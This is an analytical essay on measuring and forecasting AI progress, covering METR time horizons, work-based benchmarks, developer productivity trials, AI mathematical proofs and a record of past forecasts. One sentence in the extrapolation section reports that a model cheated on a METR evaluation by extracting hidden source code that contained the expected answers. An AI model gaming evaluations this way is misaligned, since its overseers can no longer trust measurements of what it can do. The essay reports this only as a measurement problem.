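One of Naam's three objections to this comparison is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. METR's November chart gives some reason to doubt the 26.7-hour figure, because it put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, and 80% horizons are still about five times shorter, Astra's 80% horizon is about 8 hours. OpenAI's internal horizon would then be 40 times shorter rather than 133 times, which is still a very large difference.

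Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could help explain why the ratio rises from 33 to 133 when the comparison switches to the best model from any company. It can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's internal results with benchmark estimates for the same models. Anthropic's agents may do better on Anthropic's own work, but Naam complains that the company hasn't published data detailed enough to check this.

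The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible from the start, is more serious than it sounds. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an idea work that never could. METR has timed people completing most of its tasks, so few of its tasks can be impossible. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. Given the typical slope of METR's curve, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80% overall.

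The two horizons may also measure different people's working time. METR times contractors who are new to the code, and on METR's own software they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, the same work counts as a much shorter task at OpenAI than at METR. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of roughly 2- to 7-fold, which a modest share of impossible tasks could explain.

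So the 33-fold gap may come mostly from differences in what the two horizons measure. Naam is still right that the gap matters in practice. Employers have experienced staff and hand out vague or hopeless tasks, so someone who takes METR's chart to mean that AI can take over a week of an employee's work will be badly disappointed.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's trend. Whether the gap is widening matters more for the future than its size, since a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged.

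We can use the success rates in OpenAI's report for a rough check over a slightly longer period. We can treat tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, and draw METR's curve through the two points for each month.

| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
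| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than the 3.6-month doubling on METR's November chart but faster than the seven-month doubling METR reported in 2025, which people already considered rapid. The 80% horizon hardly grew. On these figures, agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones.

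The estimate of the 80% horizon is fragile, however, because it extrapolates from tasks of at least two hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. If agents had succeeded at 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would be under 6 minutes, and it would have nearly tripled by October. Naam's estimate of 12 minutes for OpenAI is close to the 16 minutes here, so the current level seems about right, but the growth rate is much less certain.

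If the share of impossible tasks stays the same, they shorten the horizon by the same factor each time, so they can't explain slow growth. But the share could rise as researchers trust agents with more speculative work. OpenAI could test this by giving old and new models the same sample of past tasks, which would also remove the effect of changes in what researchers delegate. Until it does, Naam's case that reliability is improving slowly is plausible but unproven. The doubling in success on longer tasks is evidence against the broader claim that real-world progress is slow.

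### Code that passes its tests

METR has also examined whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. METR's *Notes* (2026) summarises a study from March in which open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Code can pass every test and still break another part of the program or ignore the project's conventions.

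The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 33% in August 2024 to 80.9% in February 2026. If maintainers would have rejected half the passing changes at both dates, the share of problems with an acceptable solution rose from about 17% to 40%. Both the score and the share of acceptable work would then have grown 2.4-fold. Acceptable work would have grown more slowly if the rejection rate rose as developers trained models harder to pass tests. METR also cautions that the agents had no human feedback. People often revise a change after a maintainer comments on it, so some of the rejected work might have been accepted after one more revision.

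In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of whether AI saves programmers time. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by about 20%. The result is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity.

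In a February 2026 follow-up with newer models, however, METR estimated that developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers about 4% less, although the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially and that the true gain was probably larger than the data showed.

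The data understated the gain because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to help a lot. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and does nothing for the rest. If the developer withholds every task that AI speeds up, the trial will find no benefit. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so time per task no longer measures how much they get done in a day. METR therefore considers this trial design unreliable. The change since early 2025 is probably real, but the trials can't measure how fast the benefit is growing.

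### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in autumn 2025, tests AI on work that people are normally paid for in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in about 48% of comparisons.

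The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as video animation, architecture and game development. Human reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Manus, the best agent at launch, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

These results come from almost the same month, so AI progress can't explain the difference. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the output is usually something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A freelance project can require many connected files, specialised software and visual checking, and one serious fault can make the whole delivery unacceptable. If a project has 20 independent parts and an agent has an 85% chance of getting each one right, it has less than a 4% chance of getting them all right. A model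 can therefore be nearly as good as an expert at single pieces of work and still fail almost all whole projects.

The same arithmetic means that success on whole projects could rise quickly as the agent becomes more reliable on each part. At 95% reliability per part, it would complete 36% of the projects, and at 99% it would complete 82%. The launch score of 2.5% shows how far AI was from replacing freelancers in 2025, but it is a poor basis for predicting how long replacing them would take.

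Scores on GDPval rose very fast. GPT-5, released in August 2025, matched or beat the experts in about 39% of comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI both created the test and reported the scores, but the tasks are far more varied than mathematics and programming, and people judged the quality of the work. The scores are good evidence that recent gains extend beyond tasks that a computer can check, at least when someone else has already defined the task.

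### More code than finished software

Even when AI helps with individual tasks, customers may see much less of the benefit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise to match either. At the upper estimate, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

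Some of the extra activity may have gone into better or larger releases, which a count of releases would miss. Downloads also depend on how much software people want, and AI doesn't give them more time to use it. But the gap is large enough to suggest that writing code was often not the bottleneck in software.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship software only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are any better off. He expects other fields to follow this pattern. He thinks AI can take over any task that someone can specify, but people remain the bottleneck because they do the hard-to-specify work in between. He therefore predicts no sudden jump even if AI automates every well-defined task in most office jobs.

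This explains well why output has lagged behind test scores so far, but it is weaker as a forecast because it assumes that AI won't learn to do the work in between. Narayanan concedes that agents' present limits in creativity and judgement might disappear soon. Narayanan worries more about science as a whole, which has slowed by most measures even as individual researchers have become more productive. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas.

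AI research shows a similar mismatch. Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Grendel1209's Shortform*, cites OpenAI's November charts, in which researchers' use of agents had risen by about 900% since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good and should have given OpenAI a similar boost.

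The objection is reasonable but not decisive. Even if a chip shortage limits the number of experiments, agents could help researchers choose better ones or catch mistakes before a run begins, and a few good ideas can matter more than hundreds of extra experiments. There is some evidence that agents provide such help. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

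A large increase in code can also mean a smaller but still important gain in productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The eightfold figure may therefore overstate the benefit by a factor of about four.

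### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of test scores being matched by real achievements. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the result helped alarm many people in the AI industry.

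Memorization can't explain a proof that nobody had found before, so it is very hard to argue that AI has only become better at taking tests. A forecaster in 2024 who expected rising mathematics scores to have no consequences outside benchmarks would have been badly wrong.

The success is still on a verifiable task, where even a low success rate can be enough. If an agent has a 1% chance of proving a result on each independent attempt, 500 attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one proof, and a computer can pick out a correct one with little computation. If an agent instead writes research proposals, of which 1% are excellent, and an expert needs an hour to judge each, the expert would have to read for about 100 hours to find an excellent one, and might miss it. This difference in how easily results can be checked is one reason why AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis while OpenAI's agents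 fail at more than half of the tasks that take a researcher an afternoon.

Mathematical results that haven't been fully checked by computer have some of the same problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

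One way to test whether AI is producing more knowledge overall is to count discoveries over time. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did this in August 2026 using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, as METR's *Notes* describes. Their work came before the Riemann proof and OpenAI's October release, so a count now would include far more from AI. But a count gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a minor lemma. It can also jump when people first try a new model on long lists of old problems, then fall once the model has solved those it can. A lasting acceleration would keep the number of important discoveries high after that.

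## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Very few people expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems by 2026. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. It asked when AI would solve an open problem like one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI first solved one of the seven in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem.

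A panel of experts did better in 2025 but was still far too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year, but AI met that condition within about one year.

A forecaster who gives many events a 6% chance should expect a few of them to happen, so one surprise proves little. Judging a forecaster fairly requires many forecasts with dates and numbers.

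### Dated forecasts and their outcomes

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a prize contest for professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems that his own group had published. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly fast. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the score reached 50.3% on the day in June 2022 that the first forecasts were due, three years earlier than the forecasters had expected. He had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which had given only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

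In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. On average, superforecasters had predicted a 9.7% chance of the progress that AI went on to make on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts a 24.6% chance.

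The table adds some later forecasts. The 2025 survey comes from the AI Digest, which asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, to predict the year's progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
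|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Professional forecasters | MATH: 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% | too slow |
| August 2021 | Professional forecasters | MMLU: 57.1% in June 2022 | about 68% | too slow |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% chance | gold in July 2025 | too slow |
| 2022 | Subject experts | Olympiad gold by 2025: 8.6% chance | gold in July 2025 | too slow |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Major open mathematics problem: about 2054 | September 2026 | too slow |
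| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath: 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | accurate |
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Cybench (cybersecurity): 62% at the end of 2025 | 82% | too slow |
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified: 88% at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | too fast |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | too fast |
| August 2025 | Todd | FrontierMath: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | too slow |
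| January 2026 | Cotra | 50% time horizon: 24 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours by November | too slow |

Most of the errors are in the same direction, but they aren't independent. Both the 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament included MATH and MMLU, and several of the later rows reflect the same surprise at how good reasoning models became at mathematics. People are also more likely to write about forecasts that failed badly.

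Forecasters can also learn quickly. In July 2022, Steinhardt predicted the next year's scores on MATH and MMLU. The actual scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those forecasts, well within the expected range (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*).

Another pessimistic forecast came in late 2024, when many commentators concluded that scaling had reached its limits because larger pretraining runs seemed to bring smaller gains. They had a point about pretraining, at least at OpenAI, but they were wrong about AI progress overall, because developers got large gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

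### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimated in February 2026 that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. By August, the project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. This is a good record for such an aggressive scenario, and OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

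The scenario looked worse in August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out. Its graph projected an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year, but GPT-5's was only 25 minutes. One commenter in a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, could not see how any model would reach eight times that by December. None did, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model the following May. Some of the increase came from METR's new set of tasks, but the graph seems to have been wrong by months rather than years.

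Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also wrote in August 2025 that progress that year had been slower than in a very fast scenario Greenblatt had considered plausible. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt later raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Even so, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, as Mowshowitz points out, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

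The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, similarly came to expect slower progress during 2025, then reversed course in early 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. These forecasters seem to have given too much weight to one slow year.

Loud public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and four had failed because AI progressed more slowly than predicted. Those four include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest claims, so its sample is not typical. Todd thinks AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic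 over the past 18 months, and that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Forecasters also overestimated progress in some areas other than language models. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than expected on recognising images altered to fool the model. In the 2022 tournament, the same superforecasters who underestimated AI expected carbon-capture machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed only 0.01 million. So a general habit of underestimating technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

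### Did simple extrapolation beat expert judgement?

On the 38 questions with known answers in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that continued the current trend, and even the median of all their forecasts did not beat it. But many of these questions were about nuclear weapons, disease or climate, where little changed. A rule that predicted no change also beat the individuals, though it would have failed badly on AI benchmarks. The tournament is therefore good evidence for extrapolation in general but weaker evidence for extrapolating AI progress.

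Extrapolation also requires choosing a trend. Cotra's January forecast started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours. Continuing the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Using only the faster trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have given about 40 hours, close to what METR found in November.

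Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. That guess now looks too high, although better measurements could change that assessment. Such forecasts are getting harder to score. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

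FrontierMath shows even more clearly how much the starting point matters. The best score was 2% in late 2024, jumped to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 that December, and reached 40.7% a year later. Extrapolating these scores with the S-shaped formula that Ho and colleagues used for their index gives 96% for the end of 2026 if the trend starts at 2%, but only 60% if it starts at 24%. The actual score was 94% by September, partly because Epoch AI had corrected faulty problems. A forecaster could not have known from the earlier scores which starting point to use.

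Todd made two mistakes that many others probably shared. The first was forecasting a pace halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but progress stayed on the faster trend. The second was treating every percentage point as equal, although near the bottom of the scale, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Trend extrapolation also proved more accurate than a plausible argument about how well AI could forecast world events. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted that language models were suited to forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing original insights. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), people who extrapolated benchmark results had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had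 probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville withdrew the earlier doubts in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

Overall, extending the recent trend has predicted AI benchmark results better than most expert judgement has. It worked less well for new benchmarks such as MATH in 2021, which had almost no past results to extrapolate from.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

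The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047.

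These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Both groups gave that an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying the medians to remove that assumption gives very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Both groups were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first does.

The panel's short-term forecasts quickly became outdated. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert forecast for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030, and the median superforecaster forecast was 2028. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached eight hours, if its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as it was for earlier models.

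This doesn't refute the panel's dates for AGI, because someone can expect software scores to rise rapidly and still think most jobs will stay hard to automate. Forecasters' past accuracy also gives little reason to prefer one long-range view over another. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

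The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) estimates when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo assumes that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the added speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires programmers to be 20 times as fast. The added speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If AI makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast today, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest plausible figure, the date moves to 2030.

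The group's full model gives an earlier date because the added speed grows faster as AI takes over more of the work. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's update quote a median of October 2027 from one version of that model, and a median of February 2033 for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus as of 4 September. The project assumes in its forecasts that companies go as fast as technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the dates later. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland expects somewhat later dates than the model's because of possible data shortages and unnoticed errors.

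The shortest estimates appeared in November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for how much research Claude leads and thought almost full automation was plausible by the end of 2027. These extrapolations rely on only a few months of data.

Sceptics mostly question what benchmark scores mean, rather than whether they will rise. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that transformative AI is decades away. Epoch AI uses his disagreement with Lifland to show that people can expect the same benchmark gains and still disagree about how close they bring us to human-level AI. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he was not surprised that models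 fall short on open-ended tasks. If these sceptics are right, scores could keep rising quickly without bringing AGI much closer.

### What other technologies teach

Other technologies have much longer records than AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 of them, from transistors to beer. They repeatedly picked a past date, forecast later costs using only the data available then, and measured the errors.

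Technological progress can be modeled as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a forecast starts from the latest value rather than from a line through all the data. For instance, Epoch AI's trend line for the ECI rises by 14 points a year and stood at about 168 when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Continuing the line for a year gives 182, while a random walk with the same drift gives 188. If part of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend line is measurement error, the best forecast is between the two.

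Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for how large the errors should be. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

measured in units of the technology's usual yearly variation, squared. The τ inside the brackets is the effect of future shocks, which build up over time. The τ²/m is the effect of misjudging the drift, which grows faster with distance and shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front allows for the difficulty of estimating the usual variation from only a few years.

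The table gives the square root of the formula, so an entry of 2 means the typical error is twice the usual yearly variation.

| Forecast distance | 4-year record | 7-year record | 20-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 years | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

METR's time horizons go back about seven years, to 2019, but the faster trend is only two or three years old. The formula needs more than three yearly changes, so it can't be used on a record that short. Measuring every month would help to estimate the size of the shocks, but it would do little to improve the estimate of the drift, which depends on how many years the record covers. Even if we knew the shocks' size exactly, a forecast five years ahead from a two-year record would have a τ term of 5 and a τ²/m term of 12.5, so over 70% of the expected squared error would come from not knowing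 the true trend. With a seven-year record, that share falls to about 40%.

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also vary more from year to year. If that pattern holds for time horizons, which grew 3.3-fold a year on METR's original estimate, their growth would typically vary by a factor of about 2.5 from year to year. No technology in Farmer and Lafond's data improved that fast, so this is an extrapolation. With a seven-year record, a forecast two years ahead would typically be off by a factor of about 6. Continuing the original trend from 40 hours gives 430 hours in two years, so the typical range would run from about 70 to 2,700 hours. Even the bottom of that range is well above today's horizon, so we can be more confident that horizons will grow than about how fast they will grow.

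Farmer and Lafond found that sudden changes in trend in their data were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But they dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because those showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled could have been among those 13, so the results may make progress look a little more dependable than it is. Experts weren't necessarily better at spotting the exceptions. For decades, they underestimated the cost of US nuclear power by a factor of about three.

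Forecasts based on effort, such as production or computation, may not be much more accurate than forecasts based on time. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far, much as scaling laws relate a model's performance to computation. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when a forecast based on time is badly wrong, one based on production is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. The two should differ more if production suddenly slows, as computation for AI would if money for chips ran short.

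### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Many technologies follow an S-curve, on which growth starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Sceptics often argue that AI must be on one too. They may well be right, but the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about where the ceiling is.

Suppose two S-curves for the time horizon both start at one hour and at first double every period. One levels off at 1,000 hours and the other at a million.

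| Periods elapsed | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 1 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,700 |

Although one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other, the curves differ by only 3% after five doublings, too little for any realistic measurement to detect.

This happens because the growth rate on an S-curve falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is only 10% lower than at the start. If time horizons were already at that point, their doubling time would have lengthened only from 3.6 months to 4. They would reach half the ceiling about 11 months later, when their growth rate would be half what it was at the start. A trend can therefore show little sign of slowing until about a year before its growth rate halves.

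The same fact undermines confident predictions that a slowdown is near, since the data would look the same if the ceiling were a million times higher. Forecasters can also be wrong when they know a ceiling exists. In the AI Digest survey, some forecasters expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly along the steep part of an S-curve, and the median forecast was 88%. They knew that no score could pass 100%, but they couldn't tell from earlier scores that faulty tasks put the real limit at about 84%.
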